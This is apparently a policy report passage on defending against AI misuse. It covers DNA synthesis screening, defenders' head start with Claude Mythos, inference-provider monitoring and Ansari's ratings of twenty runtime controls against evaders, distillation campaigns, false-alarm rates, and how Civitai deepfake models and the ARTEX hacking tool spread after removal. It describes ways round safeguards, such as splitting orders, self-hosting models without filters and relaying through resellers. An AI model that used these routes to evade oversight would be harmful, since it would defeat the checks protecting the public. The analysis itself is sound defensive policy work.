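Toner calls the time between an ability first appearing in a frontier model and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. In its safety report on the research tool Deep Research, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

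She sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the spread of an ability, or researchers can forecast the ability earlier, so that defenders start before the first model has it. Forecasting is attractive because it places no burden on users, but a government has to be willing to spend money on a danger that doesn't exist yet.

### Screening orders for DNA

A chatbot might explain how to make a virus, but it can't supply the material. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, and some print it themselves on benchtop machines. Screening makes these suppliers responsible for checking who is buying and what they want to make.

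A DNA order is a string of chemical letters, called nucleotides, which software can compare with the sequences of known pathogens. Under the American framework of 2024, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the supplier checked the order in stretches of 200 nucleotides, along with the protein building blocks they code for. If the closest match belonged to a regulated pathogen or toxin, the supplier treated the order as a "sequence of concern", unless the identical sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism. A vaccine laboratory may need the same sequence for legitimate work, so the supplier also has to check the customer.

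A DNA supplier is a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, so protecting the target in biology still means regulating an intermediary. But the supplier is better placed to prevent misuse than most intermediaries in AI. It can read the sequences it sells, whereas a model host learns little from a file of weights, and it can prevent delivery by refusing to ship an order.

The White House replaced the 2024 framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the new policy's main requirements:

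- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

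NIST will also send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them. A violation can cost a researcher federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and it can count against the whole institution. A university therefore has a strong reason to check where its laboratories buy DNA.

The largest gap is that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that sell only to them have little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that do. According to a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of MIT identified another gap, in which an attacker orders pieces below the 50-nucleotide minimum from several companies and joins them. Cloud providers have the same problem when a developer splits a training run among them. In both cases, suppliers would have to compare orders to catch it.

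Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out in the same report that many older benchtop machines are still in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. People can also alter existing DNA without ordering a new sequence.

AI weakens sequence matching because design tools can produce sequences that screening software fails to recognise. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a prototype built by Google DeepMind that puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins. The mark would help suppliers recognise designs from tools whose developers cooperate, but an attacker could presumably choose a tool that doesn't add one.

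Congress could close the funding gap. Bipartisan bills are before both chambers, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one that covers every supplier. Major American synthesis companies support legislation for the whole market. In June, scientists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter published by GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

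*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and New Zealand have parallel initiatives. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers. A supplier with only local customers has no such incentive.

Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target for 2030 of more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers. Up to one in five suppliers might still not screen both, and an attacker who knew which ones could go straight to them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and company disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily identify the weak suppliers. That conflicts with the usual practice of publishing who complies. The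 new American policy has to specify which suppliers researchers may use, but a list of certified companies also makes uncertified ones easier to find.

### A head start for defenders

The clearest cybersecurity case of 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to ORF Middle East, Anthropic unveiled the model in April through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. That head start lasted about five months, until an open-weight model from Zhipu reportedly caught up.

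Those five months had to be long enough for defenders to search their code with the model, programmers to write and test a repair, the software's maker to publish it, and everyone who runs the software to install it. The repair protects users only once they install it. Publishing it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and try to exploit it before users install the repair.

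If finding a flaw, repairing it and publishing the repair takes 90 of the 150 days, operators have 60 days left to install it. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year, on a date unrelated to the repair, then has about a one in six chance of installing it in time. Giving the software's maker a better model might shorten the first 90 days, but the hospital also needs staff who can install updates without interrupting care.

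Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and payments to people who report flaws in those institutions' systems. They are somewhat optimistic because of the history of fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Fuzzers have long outperformed unaided humans at this and are free to everyone, yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

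The precedent is encouraging but only partly fits AI. A fuzzer finds a crash, but a skilled person usually has to turn it into an attack. If an open-weight model can do both, more attackers can use the flaws it finds. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, including a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

### Harms without a good target

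Adaptation works best when an attack has to pass through something that defenders control. The table applies that test to five harms.

| Harm | What defenders can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen | Screen DNA orders, monitor disease, prepare vaccines | Some suppliers don't screen, and vaccines take time |
| A cyberattack on a power grid | Repair software, keep backups, rehearse recovery | Operators may update old equipment slowly |
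| Faked election material | Label authentic recordings, investigate, rerun a vote in extreme cases | Politicians can dismiss real evidence as fake |
| A fake nude made from a public photograph | Prosecute the maker, remove copies | The victim can't protect a photograph that is already public |
| Loss of human control over AI | Require human approval for important decisions | Supervisors may not understand what they approve |

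A country can rerun an election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done, but not every time someone publishes a fake. The case for protecting targets is weakest for sexual deepfakes, because the harm begins when the picture is made and removing copies comes too late to prevent it. Rules on hosts and nudifier sites do more for the victim than any change she can make herself.

Toner explicitly limits her argument to misuse, so it does not cover loss of control. Societies have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of living with machines more capable than people. Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptations for a gradual loss of control, such as limits on automating high-stakes decisions. These adaptations resemble duties that some laws already place on deployers.

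### Slow defences and unpaid bills

American DNA screening began as voluntary government guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a framework of screening requirements for federally funded researchers. After revoking that order, President Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House science office that it was unclear whether a new framework existed. A new policy appeared in November and takes full effect in October 2027.

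That is 29 months from Trump's order to full effect, almost six times the five-month lag in cybersecurity. If biological abilities spread as quickly, a government that waits for a frontier model to demonstrate one before acting will almost certainly be late. But governments can build defences before then. DNA screening is useful even against attackers who don't use AI, and officials had been working on it for more than a decade before the current worry about chatbots. Countries can also stockpile protective equipment before anyone knows which pathogen will require it.

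The delay has a lot to do with who pays. Developer rules put most of the initial cost on AI companies, while adaptation puts it on DNA suppliers, hospitals, software maintainers and taxpayers, most of whom earn nothing from the model that created the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan see the absence of new restrictions on AI companies as an advantage of resilience. They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies, and voters may find it satisfying to see those companies bear the burden.

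The new DNA policy requires NIST to write standards, verify screening software and test suppliers, but only "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money, according to Wang Fang. Without that funding, even a well-designed policy could leave suppliers waiting for the tests they need to pass.

A levy on frontier developers could pay for some of this work, though it would be hard to collect from a foreign company that gives its weights away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests instead that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear proportionate liability for foreseeable harms. Liability might compensate some victims, but court awards would come only after an attack, too late to fund the repairs a hospital needs beforehand.

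### Buying time with supply rules

Most advocates of adaptation still want some control over supply. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release frontier models in stages to give society more time to prepare. Toner supports keeping new abilities private for months or even years before open equivalents appear. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, but they reject containment as a permanent solution.

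The Mythos case supports combining protecting targets with policing supply, since defenders would have had no head start if Anthropic had published the weights in April. Rules on cloud access might lengthen such a head start by making it harder for foreign competitors to train an equivalent model.

A Lawfare article on export controls is sceptical that denying computing power has this effect. It argues that three years of American restrictions on chips did not create a durable gap with China, and that the gap narrowed. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Popularity is a poor measure of the gap, since cheap models attract customers even if they are less capable. And no one knows how quickly Chinese developers would have advanced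 with unlimited chips. The controls may have delayed them by some months without preventing the gap from closing.

Supply rules also can't guarantee how long the buffer will last. Toner warns that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Delaying the next release wouldn't help then, because attackers would already have the files.

A delay also has no value if defenders don't use it. A government that asks a developer to hold back a model could at the same time decide which hospitals and utilities get early help, pay for their fixes and count how many have installed them. If few have installed them by the third month, officials can still send engineers while the attackers' tools are worse than the defenders'.

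## What intermediaries can observe and tell apart

When a developer holds back a model with dangerous abilities, it usually still lets some customers use it. The delay lasts longer if somebody notices customers who misuse or copy the model. Most rules on intermediaries also depend on being able to spot such activity. A firm can't stop an activity it doesn't recognise, and if it can't tell the activity from lawful work, it will either let both through or block both.

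### What each intermediary sees

The table sets out what each kind of intermediary normally learns in the course of its business.

| Intermediary | Identity | Volume | Model files | Requests and answers | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | The customer, sometimes behind a shell company | Chip-hours | Can't normally inspect them | Can't normally inspect them | Yes |
| Model host | The uploader's account, often unverified | Downloads | Yes | Only for models it runs itself | Only for paid services |
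| Inference provider | The account holder, who may be relaying for others | Number and length of requests | Yes | Yes, but it may not keep them | Yes |
| Deployer | Its own staff and customers | Use of its own product | Only if it runs the model itself | Yes, for its own product | From its own customers |
| App store or search engine | The seller or the site's address | Installs or clicks | No | No | App stores often do |
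| Payment firm | The merchant | Sales | No | No | Yes |

Seeing a lot about customers matters less to an intermediary than being able to tell guilty ones from innocent ones. Some intermediaries can do this without guessing what a customer intends. A cloud provider can tell that a customer who rents 29,000 linked chips for 100 days is almost certainly training a large model. A host can send a test picture to an image editor to see whether it undresses people. A payment firm can compare its merchants with a regulator's list of illegal sites.

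Other activities differ from lawful work only in their purpose. A request to find flaws in hospital software could come from the hospital or from a gang planning to extort it, and the inference provider may not be able to tell which from reading the request. The hospital and the gang each know their own purpose, but only the hospital will comply with a duty on deployers. The inference provider therefore faces the hardest judgements, even though it has the fullest view of what people do with a model.

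### Monitoring by inference providers

Inference providers already measure use closely because they charge for it. Ansari examined the documentation of four services: Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. All four count the tokens (short pieces of text) in each request and answer. They also link requests to an account and can suspend the account or limit how many requests it sends.

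Intermediaries don't keep the contents of requests and answers for long. OpenAI stores its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content left out of the logs or not stored at all. Google's standard period is 90 days. For a few powerful models, including Claude Mythos, Google logs requests and answers for 60 days, whatever the developer's own policy. If the police learn of an attack four months later, the ordinary logs will probably be gone.

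The companies filter harmful content in different ways. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers have to call separately. Google lets customers set the strictness for four categories of harm and adds fixed filters for child abuse material and personal data. A law that required only "output filtering" would mean something different at each company, and a regulator would have to specify who may weaken the filter.

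Two companies may also check the same request. When someone sends a picture to an Anthropic model through Google's service, Google looks for suspected child abuse material with its own classifier, in addition to Anthropic's filters. This gives some protection if one company's filter fails, but a deployer can't learn all the rules that apply to its requests from the model developer's policy alone.

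### Twenty ways to control a running model

Ansari's study, published in September 2026, lists twenty mechanisms that governments could apply while a model is running. Six monitor use, for instance by counting tokens. Seven verify claims, for instance by having a chip certify which model it is running. Seven enforce rules, for instance by filtering answers or cutting off a customer. Ansari looked for each mechanism in the four companies' documentation as it stood on 22 May 2026 and rated how close it was to practical use.

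Fifteen of the twenty use technology that at least one major company has in production. Two need another two or three years of work, two need five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. Companies already use much of the technology in production for billing, preventing abuse and allocating capacity, so a regulator could require it fairly soon. But a regulator can't necessarily trust a commercial product as a control. Several companies offer tools that report a model's test results, for example, but none signs the results in a way that would let an outsider detect tampering.

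Ansari then asked whether each mechanism would work against someone trying to evade it. The table gives the number, out of twenty, that Ansari rated adequate.

| Who is trying to evade the rule | Few resources | Moderate resources | State-level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user of the service | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| A deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Against a state-level deployer, three mechanisms give partial protection and the other 17 are inadequate. This is close to true by definition, because a deployer with that much money can run the model on its own machines, without any provider's meter or filter. The fall from nine to two is more informative, because a deployer needs only moderate resources to host a model itself and leave the filter out. A provider's controls will therefore mostly catch casual misuse.

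Ansari rates capability tests as adequate against people who fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, because a test can reveal that the model has changed. Ansari concedes that this rating may be too generous, since a fine-tuner could skip the test or submit a different model.

These ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two. The usual measure of agreement between raters was 0.74, which counts as substantial, but a simpler version gives only 0.53. The table is based on the ratings against evaders, which no second person checked. Ansari also confirmed the companies' features by searching their documents for keywords rather than reading them in full (Amazon's guide has about 4,800 pages). The table's overall pattern is therefore more credible than its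 exact numbers.

Ansari also considered who could make the best use of the mechanisms. Cloud platforms and marketplaces could base their customer rules on ten of them, a national regulator could rely on seven, and a voluntary industry body could rely on one. That supports the case for duties on inference providers, as long as the model runs on their servers.

### Campaigns spread across several providers

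Even a provider with excellent monitoring sees only its own customers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint warning issued in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies spread this activity across several providers and platforms so that no single one could detect it.

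The agencies are accusing foreign competitors of American firms, so their account of the motives deserves some caution, but the difficulty they describe is general. They acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique, and a business building a small customer service model may also collect many answers from a larger one. Whether it is breaking the rules depends on who it is, what its contract allows and what it does with the answers. A provider that sees only part of the activity has even less evidence to judge by.

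*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article on the legal commentary site Just Security, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed information about such campaigns in 2026. That was at least a year after the agencies' date for the first campaign, though the companies may have known earlier. The article also cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. He said that distillation had helped to narrow American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. It is hard to say how much of the change comes from distillation and how much from Chinese developers' own research.

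The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and services that route requests to many models compare their records, with each contributing the part of a campaign it can see.

### Sharing reports between competitors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But Meserole testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it. The forum also includes Amazon and Meta, but not SpaceX's AI division or any start-up, so its members can't check whether a suspicious customer also has an account at a small reseller.

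Antitrust law is an obstacle to sharing information about customers, because competitors who do so and agree whom to refuse can look like a cartel. In 2015, Congress exempted the sharing of certain cybersecurity information from antitrust law, going further than the antitrust authorities' 2014 statement on cyber threats. Just Security explains that the exemption doesn't cover the newer risks from AI models. In late 2024, the authorities also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which left company lawyers with less guidance.

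The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026, would extend the 2015 approach to six kinds of AI security risk, including help with biological weapons and distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that significantly threatens national security. A company sued for sharing information would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. Just Security's contributors support the bill, and their institute advised its sponsors. Senators also sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

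The July bill would also protect agreements to delay the release of models. These agreements threaten competition much more than a shared list of suspicious accounts does. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about such coordinated slowdowns for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Congress could protect shared lists of suspicious accounts without protecting agreements to delay releases.

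Guidance would be quicker, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government could authorise cooperation on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. If Miller is right, cautious lawyers are holding up some exchanges that are already legal.

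Removing the antitrust problem wouldn't make sharing easy. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a sharing centre with a legal safe harbour for five developers, four large data centre operators and the national security agencies. The centre would cover more of the chain than the Frontier Model Forum does, but would still leave out model hosts and the smaller services that relay requests.

Privacy law may be as much of an obstacle to sharing records as antitrust law. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) interviewed merchants and platform workers about customers who use fake pictures to claim refunds. Ten of the 29 participants thought that privacy rules obstruct fraud databases shared between platforms. One of them added that platforms struggle to link several accounts to one offender even where customers must register under their real names. AI providers often know less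 about their customers than these platforms do, so even if they could legally share records, they might still fail to link accounts to the same offender.

### One alarm in a hundred

Even an accurate test can flag mostly legitimate customers when malicious ones are rare. Suppose an inference provider has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are malicious, and its test catches 99 percent of the malicious customers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The test would flag 99 malicious customers and 9,999 legitimate ones.

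| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

Only about 1 percent of the alarms are correct. The test is very good by most standards, but innocent customers outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent customer in 10,000.

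If the provider suspends everyone it flags, it cuts off about a hundred innocent customers for each malicious one. Having staff review each alarm for half an hour instead would take about 5,000 hours, or three people's work for a year, which a large provider can afford. So the test is useful for deciding which accounts to review, but a poor basis for automatic suspension.

A second test would help. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, 98 malicious and 100 innocent customers would fail both, so about half the customers still flagged would be malicious. In practice the mistakes overlap. A security researcher who asks about attacks all day or a novelist writing about a poisoner will probably fail both tests.

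A provider that tests each request separately can flag many innocent customers. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent requests at random, a customer who sends 500 of them in a month has a 99 percent chance of being flagged at least once. The provider therefore has to look for patterns over time, which requires it to keep more of what customers write.

Compute providers have an easier task, because a size threshold excludes nearly all innocent customers before any test begins. If 1,000 customers rent enough chips to train a large model and ten of them are hiding what they do, the same test produces about ten true alarms and ten false ones. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a duty to check a few very large customers is easier to carry out than a duty to find a few dangerous conversations among billions.

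### Suspicious-activity reports in banking

Banks have had both kinds of duty for decades. An American bank must report cash transactions above $10,000, which requires only counting, and suspicious activity, which requires judgement. A duty to report large training runs resembles the cash rule, while monitoring requests for misuse resembles looking for suspicious activity and is fully subject to the base-rate problem.

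Ansari considers bank monitoring the closest existing model for AI. Governments built it over thirty years in more than 200 jurisdictions, which suggests that private firms can check customers at very large scale. Authorities adjust the reporting thresholds over time, and national agencies exchange information across borders. But Ansari gives no figure for how many suspicious-activity reports prove useful, so the comparison shows that such a system can operate, not whether most of its reports are right.

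Penalties affect how many reports firms send, as the Bank of Boston's fine showed. An inference provider that can be fined for missing an offender but not for raising a false alarm has good reason to forward all 10,098 alarms to the police without sorting them first.

American platforms must report child abuse material to a national clearing house when they find it. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that documented poor-quality reports and overloaded police. Illegal images are easier to recognise than dangerous intentions, so reports about AI conversations could be worse. A law could reduce the number of poor reports by requiring a person to review each alarm before the provider reports it, and by requiring the authorities to tell providers which reports were useless.

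Ansari also looks at aviation, where specialists recommend keeping safety reports separate from questions of liability and having an independent body investigate. This would suit reports about a provider's own failures. A company that discovers its filter has missed something for six months is more likely to report it if the report can't become the main evidence against it.

### The privacy cost of reading requests

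Ansari notes that monitoring what users ask a chatbot is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear how much of this monitoring existing privacy law allows. A payment record contains an amount, a sender and a recipient, while a chatbot request may describe an illness or a plan to leave a violent husband.

AI companies already monitor conversations and sometimes tell the police about them without being asked. Cheon and colleagues describe two cases. In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

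In the second case, reporting looks like the obvious choice only in hindsight. Other people have presumably written similar things and harmed nobody, and a company that reports them all will send the police to many homes where there is no danger. Cheon and colleagues cite a warning that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary confinement in hospital. People who expect this may also stop confiding in a chatbot, and the company then loses the warning.

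Cheon and colleagues divide the path from a private conversation to a courtroom into five stages: the conversation, automated detection, review by staff, referral to the police, and use as evidence. They argue that each move from one stage to the next needs its own justification. For example, a company might be right to report a threat to the police in time to prevent a shooting, but that would not settle whether prosecutors should use the whole conversation against the person who wrote it.

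They then had three people assess 27 public documents from six major American AI companies. No company disclosed which specific facts lead to a referral or whether it tells the user afterwards. The assessment covered published policies, not actual referrals, so the companies may have stricter internal rules, but users can't know whether they do. A law could require each large provider to publish how many conversations its software flags, how many its staff read, how many it refers, and how many referrals the police found baseless. The public could then calculate the share of correct alarms from real numbers.

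### Checks that reveal less

A provider can detect some misuse without reading what people write. It can compare a customer's number of requests with what similar customers normally send, which may reveal a large distillation campaign but not a single dangerous question. Providers can also exchange digital fingerprints of requests, a measure Just Security mentions against distillation. Two companies could then discover that they had received the same text without showing each other their other requests. As with model files, an ordinary fingerprint matches only exact copies.

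Confidential computing, which Heim and colleagues propose for checks on training, could also let a provider screen requests while its staff see only those that are flagged. An automated filter would examine requests in a sealed area of the chip, and the chip would certify which filter had run. A regulator could confirm that the provider had used the required filter, and customers could confirm that nobody had read the unflagged requests. Ansari estimates that this kind of certification is two to three years away for commercial model services. The necessary hardware exists, but none of the four companies offers such certificates through its ordinary service for sending requests to models.

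A zero-knowledge proof would provide similar assurance using only mathematics. It proves that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model or the request. Researchers have done this for small models, but it is still far too slow and expensive for the largest ones.

Neither technique makes the filter more accurate. In the example with 1,000,000 customers, the sealed area would protect the 989,901 innocent customers whom the filter passes, but staff would still read the messages of the 9,999 it wrongly flags. The provider could also run the second test inside the sealed area, before staff read any messages. At best, they would then open 198 accounts instead of 10,098.

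## Where activity goes when a channel closes

An inference provider that confirms its suspicions about a customer can close the account, but the customer may open one elsewhere. Rules on other intermediaries can fail in the same way. Most spam-advertised shops that lost a bank account after a complaint found another, and most of the leading nudifier sites were still online when the EU's ban began. Criminologists call it displacement when a rule closes one channel and activity moves to another. Supporters of regulating intermediaries expect many people to give up when the easy route closes, while sceptics expect nearly everyone to find another.

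### Civitai's ban on models of real people

By May 2025 payment processors were pressing Civitai to change its content rules, because they didn't want to be associated with non-consensual sexual images. The site hosted tens of thousands of models that reproduce a particular person's appearance, usually that of a female celebrity or a lesser-known internet personality. Later that month Civitai announced a ban on models of real people and gave their uploaders a short grace period. It then deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had collected data from the site.

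Users had started saving the models before the announcement. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they organised on the chat service Discord as soon as Civitai hinted at new rules. They downloaded models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face, and some shared a program that did this in batches. By July, Hugging Face hosted more than 5,000 of the models.

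The copies had bland names such as "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. The archivists built a separate website where a user could enter a model's old name, old address or digital fingerprint and get a link to the copy. 404 Media found the 5,000 copies by checking the Zurich researchers' list of deleted models against this website. Hugging Face's moderators could have done the same.

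Hugging Face removed little at first. About a week after 404 Media's report, Transformer followed up and sent the company the addresses of the models it had reviewed for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. By 24 July Hugging Face had taken down some of them but hadn't banned the most prolific uploaders. A few accounts seemed to have posted much of the collection, and they still offered many similar models. One model that Transformer reviewed had been on the site for almost five months, so it was uploaded before Civitai's ban.

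Part of the difficulty was that Hugging Face's policy didn't explicitly prohibit models of real people. Two of the copies depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might well want to use them for satire. A model explicitly designed to work with a pornographic image generator is a much easier case.

The copies 404 Media found amount to about a tenth of the deleted models, but the share of use that moved could be larger or smaller. It could be larger because the archivists presumably saved popular models first, and a few popular models can account for most downloads. Many users also already had the files on their own computers. But a casual user who used to type a name into Civitai now had to know that the index existed.

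404 Media counted models rather than downloads. To measure displacement, Civitai would have to publish downloads of the deleted models before the ban, and Hugging Face those of the copies afterwards. If the originals had 1,000,000 downloads in April and the copies had 200,000 in August, a fifth of the downloads would have moved to Hugging Face. These figures would still miss private exchanges and new models of the same people.

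The grace period was fair to people who had made lawful models, but it also gave the archivists time to copy everyone else's models. A host that expects this could stop public downloads on the day it announces a ban while still letting uploaders retrieve their own files.

### Who handled the attacks on South Korean banks

The Civitai models moved from one large platform to another, but the attacker who targeted South Korean financial firms in late September and early October 2026 used several intermediaries at once. By 14 October, the country's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). These totals cover all suspected AI-driven attacks, so they may include the work of more than one attacker.

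The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source program that automates security testing. A Chinese engineer with the username Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in the summer. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to whichever model the user chooses. The American security company CrowdStrike examined servers that the attacker had left open and found configuration files and records of AI sessions. The table combines CrowdStrike's findings as reported in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

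| Company | Part in the attacks | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Hosted ARTEX for public download | Where the attacker got a copy |
| A reseller of access to AI models | Probably relayed requests to DeepSeek's model | CrowdStrike calls both its role and its use "likely" |
| DeepSeek | Developed v4.1-flash, the main model | Whether DeepSeek's own servers answered the requests |
| Zhipu and xAI | Developed GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, which the attacker also used | How the attacker reached them |
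| Anthropic | Made Claude Code, the program the attacker used with those two models | Whether Anthropic's own models answered other requests |
| Server companies | Supplied a machine in Hong Kong and another that ran ARTEX | What they knew about the customer |

Claude Code, Anthropic's program for working with AI models, can also connect to models from other companies. Several news reports say the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data, but the answer could have come from either Claude or another company's model running through Claude Code.

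The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party call South Korea "an early warning" in their report on Chinese open-weight models. But CrowdStrike reported no evidence that the attacker downloaded a model's weights. If CrowdStrike is right about the reseller, the main model ran on someone else's servers and the attacker paid for access. The case is therefore a better argument for duties on inference providers and resellers than for restrictions on downloads.

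Those duties would have been hard to carry out because requests to probe a bank's systems can look legitimate. The question about selling stolen data is easier to recognise, but it probably came too late to prevent the first breaches. An identity check might not have revealed much either. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that police had linked 28 internet addresses to the attacks and found that the attacker used most of them to hide. The personal details in the AI sessions also conflicted, with a birth date that would make the person 19 and a stated age of 26.

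Suppose each of three inference providers has an independent 60 percent chance of detecting an attacker who needs only one of them. If the providers don't communicate, the attacker fails only when all three detect the misuse, which happens about 22 percent of the time. If they warn each other and can recognise the same customer, one detection is enough, and the chance of stopping the attacker rises to about 94 percent. In this example, sharing reports helps more than improving any single provider's filter. A reseller can undo much of this benefit, because the providers behind it see the reseller's account instead of the attacker's.

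### Copies of a withdrawn tool

On 8 October Autumn-27 announced that ARTEX had been misused and would become closed-source, with no further public versions or support, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The project's GitHub page disappeared at about the same time. Its open-source licence had allowed anyone to copy, change and redistribute the code, so the engineer couldn't withdraw the copies people had made.

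최 (2026), *원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산*, counted at least 50 copies and variants within two weeks, five of them in Korean, based on reporting and on analysis by the South Korean security company AhnLab. Nobody had yet confirmed a successful attack with a variant, and some variants were meant for legitimate security testing. By early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX installations on the public internet, according to an FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Many others were probably behind firewalls. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that at least a tenth of the exposed installations researchers found were used alongside other malicious tools.

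These numbers all date from after the withdrawal. They show that a lot of use remained, but without a similar count from September, they can't show how much the withdrawal prevented.

The withdrawal made the tool riskier to obtain. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance note about a ready-made copy with a hidden backdoor, which let outsiders control the computer running it. People downloaded this copy about 9,000 times, but researchers found only 62 internet-facing installations of it in early November. Some of the other downloads may be running on private networks, and many people probably never used theirs. Download counts can therefore be a poor measure of displacement.

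Cox (2026) reported in *I'm not going to remove the repository* that several people were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November. GitHub could remove the obvious copies, but renamed variants would be harder to find, and its policy of leaving attack code up for researchers may protect some copies. The withdrawal therefore tested what happens when a developer takes down a tool but the main host keeps distributing it. A coordinated removal might have had a larger effect.

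### What runs on a home computer

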